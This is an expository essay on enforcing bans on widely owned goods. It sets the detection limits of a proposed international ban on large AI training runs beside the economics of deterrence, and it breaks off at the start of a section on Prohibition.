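# Deterrence and bans on widely owned goods, from alcohol to AI training

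## What a ban on AI training would forbid and what could be detected

Many laws forbid people to make, keep or use things that much of the population owns or can easily get. American Prohibition banned alcohol, and other laws have banned heroin, copied music, unlicensed radio transmitters and, in a few countries, foreign broadcasts. Police cannot search every house, so such a ban works mostly by deterrence. The authorities catch and punish some offenders and rely on the threat of punishment to discourage the rest.

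In the 2020s a number of AI researchers proposed banning the computation used to train powerful AI models. Today that computation takes thousands of specialized chips, which few organizations can afford and which are hard to hide. But the computation needed to reach any given level of ability has been falling every year. If this continues long enough, people will be able to break such a ban with computers in ordinary offices and homes, and a government trying to enforce it will face the same difficulties as enforcers of older bans.

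### Training runs and how researchers measure them

A present-day AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. The weights determine how the model responds to any input, and a large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Engineers set them by writing a program that runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with more examples. This whole computation is called a training run. Running the finished model to answer questions, called inference, does not change the weights.

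A draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). This includes pre-training, in which a model first learns general patterns from very large quantities of data, and post-training, the later adjustment of an existing model. Under this definition, a student who adapts a small public model on a home computer carries out a training run. The student's run differs in size from that of a company building a frontier model, one at the current limit of ability, so a ban needs a measure of size to tell them apart.

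The usual measure is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as the multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs in a second. Nvidia's H100, a specialized AI chip, performs up to 990 trillion a second at a precision common in AI work, and treaty drafters use it as a yardstick. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100, whatever the hardware. The duration of a run then follows by division. For a run of 10²² FLOP (a one with 22 zeros) on 16 H100s:

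10²² ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 630,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. To estimate training costs, Scher and colleagues assume that chips work at half their nominal speed.

### Why some researchers want a limit

The case for a ban starts from the fact that nobody writes a model's weights. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can therefore say with any certainty why a model made a given choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. They think companies may soon train an artificial superintelligence, a system that surpasses people at every cognitive task. They also think such a system could pursue goals its makers never intended and disempower or kill humanity. In their view, no government should accept even a 10% chance of that.

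Two further arguments lead from this worry to a limit on training in particular. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so a regulator has to limit the amount of computation as a rough substitute for limiting abilities. And once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, a government would have to police the use of models as well as their training, which would take far more invasive measures.

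Opponents dispute the premises and the remedy. Some researchers think a pause of a few years would be enough, because AI systems could do most of the work of making AI safe. Scher and colleagues grant that this might succeed but call it an irresponsible gamble. Others would rather work on defences against misuse. Many politicians think the benefits outweigh the danger. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in November 2026 and rejected any global rules that would stifle it. Barnett (2025) favours trading some speed for safety, but concedes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that restrictions would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks.

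What counts as successful enforcement depends on how great the danger is. A country can ban a drug, fail to stop thousands of users, and still claim that the ban did some good. Scher and colleagues write that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build a superintelligence "even once". If they are right, a ban that stops 99 out of 100 violators may have failed.

### The limits in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Under it, anyone could carry out a training run below 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to submit a report in advance with the code and data, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only techniques from an approved list. The agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above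 10²³ FLOP.

The ban would also require owners to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links totaling more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task.

The limits on hardware and on computation support each other. Within the hardware limit of 16 H100s, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week, so hobbyists would not cross that line by accident. A prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years without a break even at full nominal speed, which is far too slow to be practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that much hardware. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

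Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below that size to be safe if trained with 2025 methods, and because they wanted a margin for better methods. The limit is strict enough to forbid training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to MIRI's summary, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. People could keep using existing models above the limit, but nobody could train new ones of that size. The ban also sets a separate, lower limit on post-training because developers have already published the weights of many such models. No government can recall those weights, but the limit could keep owners from greatly improving the models.

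Scher and colleagues say that all these figures are best guesses. The limit of 16 H100s is twice what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called clearly safe in their 2025 book, according to a note to the treaty text on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It. Other proposals are much looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a threshold for prohibition: 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the remaining two.

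No ban on AI training is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for one did not exist, and there is little reason to think otherwise from the news up to early December 2026. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that this agreement did not appear in a written statement. In September, American and Chinese officials had discussed an emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents. It was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

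UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks and asked for a federal law, arguing that voluntary measures are not enough. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* covers a proposal that OpenAI's leaders made at the same time to limit how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban on artificial superintelligence. None of these steps yet prohibits anyone from training a model.

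### How the chance of detection falls with size

To enforce limits like these, inspectors must know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into stopping violations at sites that inspectors already watch, tracking newly made chips, and finding existing chips in unknown locations. They expect supervision of known sites to remain feasible even if the limit falls a long way, since inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. They are nearly as confident about tracking new chips, because ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. They expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden chips, because the signs that reveal a site get weaker as the site gets smaller.

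The table shows how this happens. The descriptions and counts come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column is a simple division that assumes the H100's nominal speed, so real runs might take twice as long.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | What shows from outside | Data centres of at least this power worldwide | Shortest time for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 28 hours |
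| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 4 months |

Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents. The evidence comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to identify data centres in satellite images. It recognized every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four is a small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their figure rests on this one study. The study is good evidence that detection works at 10 MW but much weaker evidence of where it stops working, since a more determined search might find smaller sites and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

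Other methods also work less well on smaller sites. Electricity records show a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads, and a load of 0.1 MW would not stand out among millions of commercial customers. Sales records are more useful for finding smaller sites. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If each were equivalent to one H100, they would be enough for over 60,000 clusters of 16, the draft's limit. Informants help as well, though a small site has fewer employees who might talk.

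All these estimates assume that the owner does not try to hide the site. Concealment lowers the odds of detection at every size, but nobody knows by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, but they do not rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000.

The MIRI draft would regulate sites far smaller than those satellites can reliably detect. Its hardware rule begins at 16 H100-equivalents, and satellites become reliable at about 600 times that number. A site of 100 H100-equivalents could complete a prohibited run in four to eight months while looking like a storage container with air conditioning. For such sites, an enforcer would have to depend on chip records, informants and inspections. A looser limit on training compute would be easier to police but would permit much more capable models. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a site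 of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to exceed it, so anyone trying to do so faster would have to build a site that satellites can find.

Deterrence depends on the chance of punishment, which is lower than the chance of detection because the authorities must still identify the people responsible and be able to reach them. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what response would deter a violator.

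### Research on a few chips

A limit on the size of training runs doesn't stop researchers from finding better methods, which can let a small run do what once took a large one. The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research into training methods too. This research is harder to police than training because much of it takes so little hardware. Barnett, also at MIRI, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that went into two openly published model families, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and noted the hardware. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. The Transformer, the network design that underlies today's language models, came out of experiments on a single machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

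*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP, as more than the average consumer owns but "small enough to be effectively undetectable". Eight H100-equivalents is half the draft's hardware limit, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of the amount at which training runs must be reported. A researcher working at this scale would therefore break no rule on chips or training runs, and only the ban on the research itself would apply.

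Barnett counted only published experiments, so his tally leaves out failed attempts, the earlier work on which each innovation built, and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI. Scher notes that many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, and finding out which ones survive takes more chips, which makes a researcher easier to notice. Among innovations that took a significant amount of computation, the amount needed has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues the typical innovation of 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s. Satellites reliably find only sites at least ten times that size, so this growth would help enforcers less than it seems to.

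### How far consumer hardware is from sufficing

Koopmanschap and Barten deal only with specialized AI chips and leave out home computers, which is reasonable for now. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so on paper it would take about 50 to 160 home machines to match 16 H100s. In practice it would take more, because machines must constantly exchange results during training, and consumer machines have too little memory and too slow a connection to do this well. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as consumer graphics cards in 2025, and forecast that the ratio would grow to about five by 2035. In any case, Rodriguez and Cox estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum that about 99% of the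 relevant capacity is in large data centres that owners could declare.

Linked together, about 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world could train one frontier model, according to an AI Futures Project estimate that Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the estimate for the plan it recommends in *AI 2040*, under which the United States and China would jointly hold back superintelligence until 2040. Alexander thinks a government might barely manage to enlist that many devices, but never in secret. He adds that at current growth rates, consumer hardware would not reach twice its present capacity until the mid-2030s. The plan's remedies for faster growth are in dispute.

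Experience with scattered hardware supports the same conclusion. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes runs that a single company spreads over many of its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, from runs in which many independent contributors pool their machines, as they did for a model called INTELLECT-1. Only the pooled kind resembles a run on privately owned computers. According to Alexander, the largest successful decentralized run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips in different places, not laptops.

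The gap is large, but the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability falls by about two-thirds every year. This is the standard estimate, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024 and on which both Scher and colleagues and Barnett rely. At that rate, an ability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount at which the MIRI draft would forbid training, would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft would let anyone use that much without reporting it. Training a model as able as today's frontier models would take roughly 0.1% of the world's phones and computers in four years, down from 5 to 10% now, if the machines could be made to work together at all.

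This trend can speed up or slow down. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress. A ban on research might slow the fall in compute, but many experiments are too small to detect, so it is hard to say by how much. Scher and colleagues conclude that, if the historical trend continues, any verification system short of a draconian one would last only a few years before widespread consumer computers became dangerous.

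Enforcers would then be looking for a few violators among many owners of ordinary machines, and would seldom find one. Economists of crime hold that offenders weigh the chance of punishment multiplied by its size against the gain from the offence. If so, a government that can rarely detect small training runs might still deter them by raising the penalty.

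## When a heavier penalty can make up for rare detection

### The rule and Becker's argument

Suppose a person can gain an amount G by breaking a law, and the authorities punish a fraction p of such offences with a penalty worth F. The offender keeps G every time and loses F in a fraction p of cases, so the average return on an offence is

G − p × F

An offender expects to come out ahead if the gain from the offence, G, exceeds p × F, where p is the probability of being punished and F is the penalty. Economists call p × F the expected penalty, and the threat of punishment deters anyone for whom it is greater than G. F includes any proceeds of the offence that the authorities seize. It also includes prison, which takes away wages as well as freedom, so the same sentence is a heavier penalty for a high earner than for a low earner.

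Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century English philosopher, concluded that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". Economists then largely neglected the subject until Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gave it a general mathematical form. Becker treated offenders as ordinary people whose costs and benefits differ from those of their neighbours. He also asked how much a government should spend on catching them, which Bentham had not.

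Becker added up three losses to society: the harm that offences do (less what offenders gain), the cost of catching and convicting people, and the cost of punishing them. Suppose the number of offences depends only on the probability of conviction, p, multiplied by the penalty, F. If a government halves p and doubles F, people commit as many offences as before, so the harm doesn't change. The cost of punishment doesn't change either, since the courts punish half as many people twice as hard. But the government needs fewer police and prosecutors, so the total loss falls. The government can repeat this step, and Becker concluded that on these assumptions it should push p "arbitrarily close to zero" and raise F to match.

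Fines suit this scheme best because they move money from the offender to the treasury and cost society little beyond the expense of collection, whereas a prison sentence hurts the prisoner and costs the taxpayer money. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of an offence that does $1,000 of harm. A $4,000 fine that offenders pay a quarter of the time has an expected value of $1,000. So does a $10,000 fine that they pay a tenth of the time, but it needs far less policing.

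Raising penalties to make up for rare detection has some practical merit. In their later survey, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), Polinsky and Shavell point out that American parking fines were mostly under $50 and that the usual penalty for underpaying income tax was 20% of the shortfall. Most offenders could pay a good deal more, so the government could double such fines, cut enforcement and deter as many people as before. Heavier penalties have another advantage where a law sets a clear standard that people can meet. If the threat is heavy enough that everyone complies, nobody suffers the penalty and the government spends nothing on imposing it.

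Polinsky and Shavell show that a government weighing costs against benefits should normally tolerate some offences, because deterring the last few offenders costs more than the harm they do. That reasoning depends on each offence doing limited harm, so it would not apply to superintelligence if MIRI's researchers are right about the danger.

### Offenders with little to lose

Take an offence that brings in $10,000 and a government that punishes one offence in a hundred. To deter, the penalty must satisfy

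F > $10,000 ÷ 0.01 = $1,000,000

Few people have a million dollars. If the offender has only $50,000 to lose, then any fine above $50,000 has the same effect as one of exactly $50,000, and the expected penalty at a 1% chance of punishment is only $500. The government can no longer compensate with severity and has to raise the chance of punishment instead:

p > $10,000 ÷ $50,000 = 20%

Enforcers must catch and punish twenty times as many offenders as before. Deterring an offence worth $20,000 requires a 40% chance of punishment, and even certain punishment would not deter one worth more than $50,000.

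Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they cannot pay what a court awards. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects the care people take to prevent accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, and so takes too little care. Large firms can be judgment-proof too. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage, because it can never lose more than it owns.

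Governments can require people to hold a minimum of assets or buy insurance before they take up a dangerous activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that both rules can improve incentives but may also shut out people with few assets, and that insurance weakens people's incentive to take care when the insurer cannot observe how careful they are. Neither rule reaches people who intend to break a ban, because they will not come forward to comply.

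When people or firms have limited assets, fines deter them more effectively if they punish the dangerous act instead of the resulting harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of bursting and doing $10 million of damage. If the state waits for a spill, it needs a fine of $10 million. If it fines every firm that uses such a tank, $1 million is enough, and more firms can pay that. Bans on owning or making a product also apply before anyone is harmed. However, the authorities must find the tank before it bursts.

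Prison is the usual way to punish offenders who have no money. Polinsky and Shavell cite a government survey in which almost half of American jail inmates reported incomes under $600 in the month before their arrest, which suggests that fines alone could hardly have deterred them. Prison can raise F well above what an offender is able to pay. If the offender in the example would give $50,000 to avoid each year in prison, adding a ten-year sentence to the fine brings F to $550,000, and a 2% chance of punishment would be enough to deter him. So offenders who cannot pay large fines do not by themselves defeat Becker's argument when the gain is modest. But F still has a maximum, at life imprisonment or death, and that would not deter a person willing to die for a cause. The other objections apply to long sentences as much as to large fines.

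### How offenders and courts respond to extreme penalties

One of these objections concerns people whom the threat fails to deter. George Stigler, a colleague of Becker's in the economics of crime, raised it in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), an essay first published in 1970. He argued that if the law executes people for a minor assault as well as for murder, it gives an assailant no reason to stop short of murder. Likewise, a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence, and it disappears when both offences carry the maximum penalty.

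Suppose the chance of punishment is 10%, the heaviest possible penalty is $50,000, and the law imposes it for both a small offence worth $6,000 and a large one worth $9,000. The expected penalty is $5,000 either way, so an offender expects to gain $1,000 from the small offence and $4,000 from the large one, and chooses the large one. If the law cuts the penalty for the small offence to $10,000, its expected penalty falls to $1,000 and the offender switches to it, because he now expects to gain $5,000. But people for whom the small offence is worth only $3,000, whom the old penalty deterred, will now commit it too. Polinsky and Shavell note this conflict and suggest another way to discourage the worse offence, which is to look harder for those who commit it. For example, police can put more effort into finding kidnappers who kill than those who don't.

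Judges and juries also respond to penalties. Becker noted that courts might be unwilling to convict when punishments are very heavy, and that English courts in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries seldom carried out the death penalties prescribed for lesser crimes. Andreoni added this response to the theory in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991). Jurors must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and they want to be surer when a mistake would do more harm, so the chance of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Suppose the police find 20% of offenders and juries convict half of them, with a fine of $10,000. The expected penalty is $1,000. If a fine of $40,000 makes juries convict only one defendant in ten, the expected penalty falls to $800, and the harsher law deters less. Andreoni concluded that imposing the maximum penalty for every crime may encourage crime, and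 that penalties should rise with the seriousness of the offence.

Courts that dislike a severe sanction may weaken the law without acquitting, by convicting the defendant of a lesser crime. *Optimal Magnitude & Probability of Fines when Courts Dislike Punishment* (2018) considers an offence that does harm of 100 and carries a maximum sanction of 2,000. With a 5% chance of punishment, the expected penalty equals the harm. If the lesser crime carried a sanction of 400, the expected penalty would be 20, a fifth of what the legislature intended. American juries under Prohibition are the best-known example of reluctance to punish.

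Offenders can spend money to avoid being caught. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that because of this spending the highest possible fine is not always the best one. In the earlier example, the offence is worth $10,000 and carries a 20% chance of a $30,000 penalty, so the offender expects to lose $6,000. Suppose he could halve his risk by spending $3,500 on hiding. That would save him only $3,000, so he doesn't hide. If the government doubles the penalty to $60,000, the expected penalty rises to $12,000, which would deter him if he couldn't hide. But hiding now saves him $6,000, so he pays the $3,500, expects to lose another $6,000 in penalties, and still gains $500 from the offence. The doubled penalty has not prevented the offence, and the police now catch half as many offenders.

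Drivers who buy radar detectors and firms that conceal price-fixing cartels both try to avoid detection. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) modelled cartels and found that a higher fine can lead members to overcharge their customers more instead of giving up the cartel, though only where the authorities also run a leniency programme for firms that confess. Langlais, in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, extended Malik's model and found that the maximum fine can still be best when offenders' efforts to hide respond more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity. Even then, a tougher policy may lead to fewer arrests while people commit more crimes, so arrest figures are a poor guide to whether a harsh law is working.

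### Risk, error and belief

The rule G < p × F assumes that people are risk-neutral, meaning that they treat a 1% chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $10,000. Most people are risk-averse and would pay something to avoid a small chance of ruin, so a rare, heavy fine frightens them more than its average suggests. Although this favours Becker's scheme as a deterrent, Polinsky and Shavell show that a government that counts offenders' welfare must also count the burden of risk, and that the best fine is then usually below the maximum.

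Criminals may like risk. Becker showed that, in his model, people who respond more to a rise in the chance of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty must like risk, at least over that range. A small chance of a terrible punishment deters such people relatively weakly, so the government should not cut detection to nearly nothing.

Longer prison sentences can fail to make up for rarer punishment even when offenders have no taste for gambling, because people discount the future. Suppose each year in prison weighs 10% less in the offender's mind than the year before. A ten-year sentence then weighs 6.5 times as much as its first year alone, and a twenty-year sentence 8.8 times as much. Doubling the sentence from ten years to twenty while halving the chance of punishment therefore cuts the deterrent by about a third. The prisons also hold as many people as before, so the only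 saving is on police and courts. Shame has a similar effect, since much of the disgrace comes from having been in prison at all.

Mistakes weaken the threat in a less obvious way. Let a be the chance that a court wrongly acquits a guilty person whom the authorities have accused, and c the chance that it wrongly convicts an innocent one. An offender now faces an expected penalty of (1 − a) × p × F. But a law-abiding person faces one too, of c × p × F. Only the difference between them is a reason to obey the law, so the condition for deterrence becomes

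G < (1 − a − c) × p × F

With a 10% chance of detection and a $50,000 fine, the expected penalty is $5,000. If courts wrongly acquit 20% of guilty defendants and wrongly convict 10% of innocent ones, the effective deterrent falls to $3,500. Stigler had already argued, without a formula, that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence.

When a good is widely owned but few owners use it illegally, even a fairly accurate test can accuse more innocent people than offenders. Suppose 1,000 of a device's million owners use it illegally, and inspectors check a tenth of all owners at random. If their test wrongly accuses one innocent person in a hundred, they will on average catch at most 100 offenders and accuse 999 innocent people. Polinsky and Shavell observe that law-abiding people usually far outnumber offenders, and that this can justify a much lower fine if people are risk-averse. If people are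 risk-neutral, the maximum penalty remains best in their model, because a government that raises the penalty can check fewer people and so convict fewer innocent ones. But each innocent person convicted then suffers the maximum penalty, which many people would reject as unjust even if fewer innocent people are convicted.

All of this assumes that people know p and F, but they are deterred by the chance of punishment they perceive. Governments sometimes keep the true figure secret in the hope that people will overestimate it. People can also underestimate it. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if police raise the chance of punishment from 10% to 15%, people may take a year or more to notice, and the extra spending adds little deterrence in the meantime.

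### The evidence on certainty and severity

Becker (1968) reported that people with judicial experience widely believed the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity, and early statistics on seven major felonies in the American states supported this belief. *Economics of Crime* (Eide, Rubin and Shepherd, 2006) reports that most studies found that the probability of punishment deters crime, as does its severity to a lesser degree.

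Much of that early evidence was shaky. Cities with a lot of crime hire more police, so a simple comparison can make police look like a cause of crime. Later researchers looked for cases where the risk or the penalty changed for reasons unrelated to local crime. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) examines one in Buenos Aires. In July 1994 terrorists bombed the city's main Jewish centre, and the government put police guards outside Jewish institutions. Thieves stole about 75% fewer cars on those blocks than on blocks without guards, although the penalty for car theft had not changed. The guards made arrest nearly certain for anyone who stole a car in front of them, but thefts did not fall noticeably one or two blocks away.

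California's "three strikes" law of 1994, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years to life, is a good test of whether severe penalties deter crime. Helland and Tabarrok, in *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), compared people who had two qualifying convictions with people who had stood trial for two qualifying offences but were convicted of a lesser charge in one of them. The two groups had similar histories, but only the first faced the long sentence next time. The first group's arrest rate was 17 to 20% lower, so the threat of decades in prison did deter, but only modestly.

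Lee and McCrary, in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (2017), found an even smaller effect. They studied young offenders in Florida around their eighteenth birthday, when the law begins to treat them as adults and the expected time in custody jumps. If severity mattered much, offending should have dropped sharply that week. It fell by about 2%, too little to distinguish from no change.

A result from Italy suggests, by contrast, that heavier penalties can deter. In 2006 the Italian parliament released thousands of prisoners early, on condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Two people convicted of the same crime could therefore face different penalties for reoffending, depending only on when they had entered prison. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (2009), estimated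 that each additional month of threatened prison lowered the chance of reoffending by 1.3%. These former prisoners knew exactly how many extra months they faced, whereas people who have not read the criminal code rarely know the penalties for a crime.

In his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters much more than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening already long sentences deters too little to justify its cost. He noted that the evidence on certainty concerns the chance of arrest, and that there is much less evidence that a higher chance of conviction or prison after arrest has the same effect. Chalfin and McCrary's review, *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), found strong evidence that crime responds to police numbers and job opportunities, and weaker evidence that it responds to harsher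 sentences. Braga and colleagues (2019) reviewed 78 tests of policing concentrated on small high-crime areas, and 62 of them reported notable reductions.

This evidence has limits. Most of the studies concern street crime, which is often impulsive, and a firm that plans an offence for months with legal advice may consider the penalty more carefully. No one has tested Becker's argument directly by cutting detection a hundredfold and raising the penalty a hundredfold. But the evidence does undermine the assumption that the probability of detection, p, and the penalty, F, are interchangeable. A government that cuts p and raises F in the same proportion will probably lose deterrence, and it should expect to lose more as sentences get longer.

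### When violations outrun enforcement

Becker's argument treats p as something a government chooses. In practice a government chooses how many police officers, courtrooms and prison cells to have, and p also depends on how many people break the law. Polinsky and Shavell mention this only in a footnote, but it matters a great deal for a ban that many people might defy at once.

Suppose 100 people could each gain $2,000 from an offence with a $10,000 penalty, and the authority can punish ten people a year. If all 100 offend, each has a 10% chance of punishment and an expected penalty of $1,000, so they all carry on. If only ten offend, the authority can punish them all, so the expected penalty is $10,000 and they stop. At 50 offenders, the chance of punishment is 20% and the expected penalty equals the gain. Offending spreads if more than 50 people offend and dies out if fewer do. The same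 law, budget and penalty can therefore lead to widespread compliance or widespread offending, depending on how many people offend at the start.

A government facing general defiance can raise the penalty above $20,000, if offenders have that much to lose. It can also expand its capacity until it can punish more than 20 people a year, at which point offending collapses even if it starts at 100 people. Almost nobody is then left to punish, so a temporary increase in enforcement may be enough, and it can result in less punishment than there was before.

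In *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), drug policy researchers Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer proposed punishing offenders in an announced order. The authority in the example would publish a list of all 100 people and say that it will punish offenders in the order of the list, instead of punishing ten at random. The ten people at the top now face certain punishment if they offend, so they obey. That leaves the authority's full capacity available for the next ten, who also obey, and so on down the list. Nobody offends or is punished, and the authority needs no more police than before. Using game theory and computer simulations, Kleiman and Kilmer found that concentrating punishment in this way brings a population into compliance with less punishment than spreading it evenly, especially if the authority gives warnings first.

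The method needs an authority that can see who is offending and lacks only the means to punish them all. If offences are hidden, the authority is limited by how many people it can inspect, and a list helps less. Suppose it can inspect only ten of the 100 people each year. If it spreads the inspections evenly, each offender faces a 10% chance of punishment, and nobody is deterred. If it draws all ten inspections from a known group of 40, members of that group face a 25% chance and an expected penalty of $2,500, and they obey. This is better than deterring no one, but the remaining 60 know that they can offend without being punished. Polinsky and Shavell attribute the idea to Lando and Shavell, whose example was a tax office that audits only people whose surnames begin with certain letters.

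Trials of concentrated enforcement have had mixed results. In Hawaii, a judge began jailing drug offenders on probation immediately, for a few days, every time they failed a drug test or missed an appointment. In a randomized trial with 493 probationers (Hawken and Kleiman 2009), police arrested 21% of those in the programme for new crimes within a year, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. The penalties were light, and probation officers could observe nearly every violation. But Lattimore and colleagues (2016) found no overall reduction in arrests when they tested the approach with more than 1,500 probationers in four counties on the American mainland. The programme may have worked in Hawaii partly because of the people who ran it.

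### Who reports the income: the Danish tax experiment

Most wage earners pay nearly all the tax they owe, although under the rule G < p × F, audits are rare enough and penalties low enough that almost everyone should cheat. In 1995 the American tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns, and a person it caught underpaying usually owed the tax plus 20%. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that each dollar a taxpayer left unpaid would cost about two cents on average.

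*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), by Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, describes an experiment with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and left the rest alone, so the results did not depend on auditors' hunches about who was cheating. The researchers then separated income that third parties report to the authority, such as wages reported by employers and interest reported by banks, from income for which the authority relies on what the taxpayer reports, such as self-employment earnings.

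People evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that a third party had reported and around 40% of the income that they reported themselves. Third parties report most Danish income, so evasion was low overall. The auditors surely missed some cash income that left no trace, so the real gap between the two rates was probably larger. Whether a person had any income that nobody else reported explained much more of the evasion than sex, age and other personal characteristics did, which suggests that the self-employed don't evade more simply because they are less honest than employees.

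These findings resolve the puzzle about audits. The audit rate is the wrong measure of p for wages, because the tax office compares each return with the employer's report. The chance of detecting a false entry is therefore close to 100% even without an audit, and a modest penalty is enough. For self-employment income, the audit rate is closer to the true chance of detection, and the penalty does not make up for that low chance.

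The following year the researchers changed the perceived risk by sending letters to randomly chosen taxpayers. They told some that the office would certainly audit them and others that it would audit half the people in their group. The penalty stayed the same. Those who received letters declared more of their self-reported income, and the threat of a certain audit had a larger effect than the threat of an even chance. The letters made no difference to income that employers and banks had already reported, because there was almost no evasion left to deter. Someone who distils spirits in a cellar or copies a friend's record is like the self-employed taxpayer, since no employer or bank reports the activity to the authorities.

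## Alcohol and illegal drugs

From January 1920 until December 1933, the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibited the manufacture, sale, transport, import and export of intoxicating liquor for drinking. In the National Prohibition Act, often called the Volstead Act, Congress defined liquor as intoxicating if it contained at least 0.5% alcohol, so the ban covered weak beer as well as whisky.

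Federal law did not forbid buying a drink. People could keep liquor at home for themselves and their guests, though they had to prove they had acquired it legally. Some states punished buyers too, but federal penalties targeted suppliers.

### Who enforced the ban

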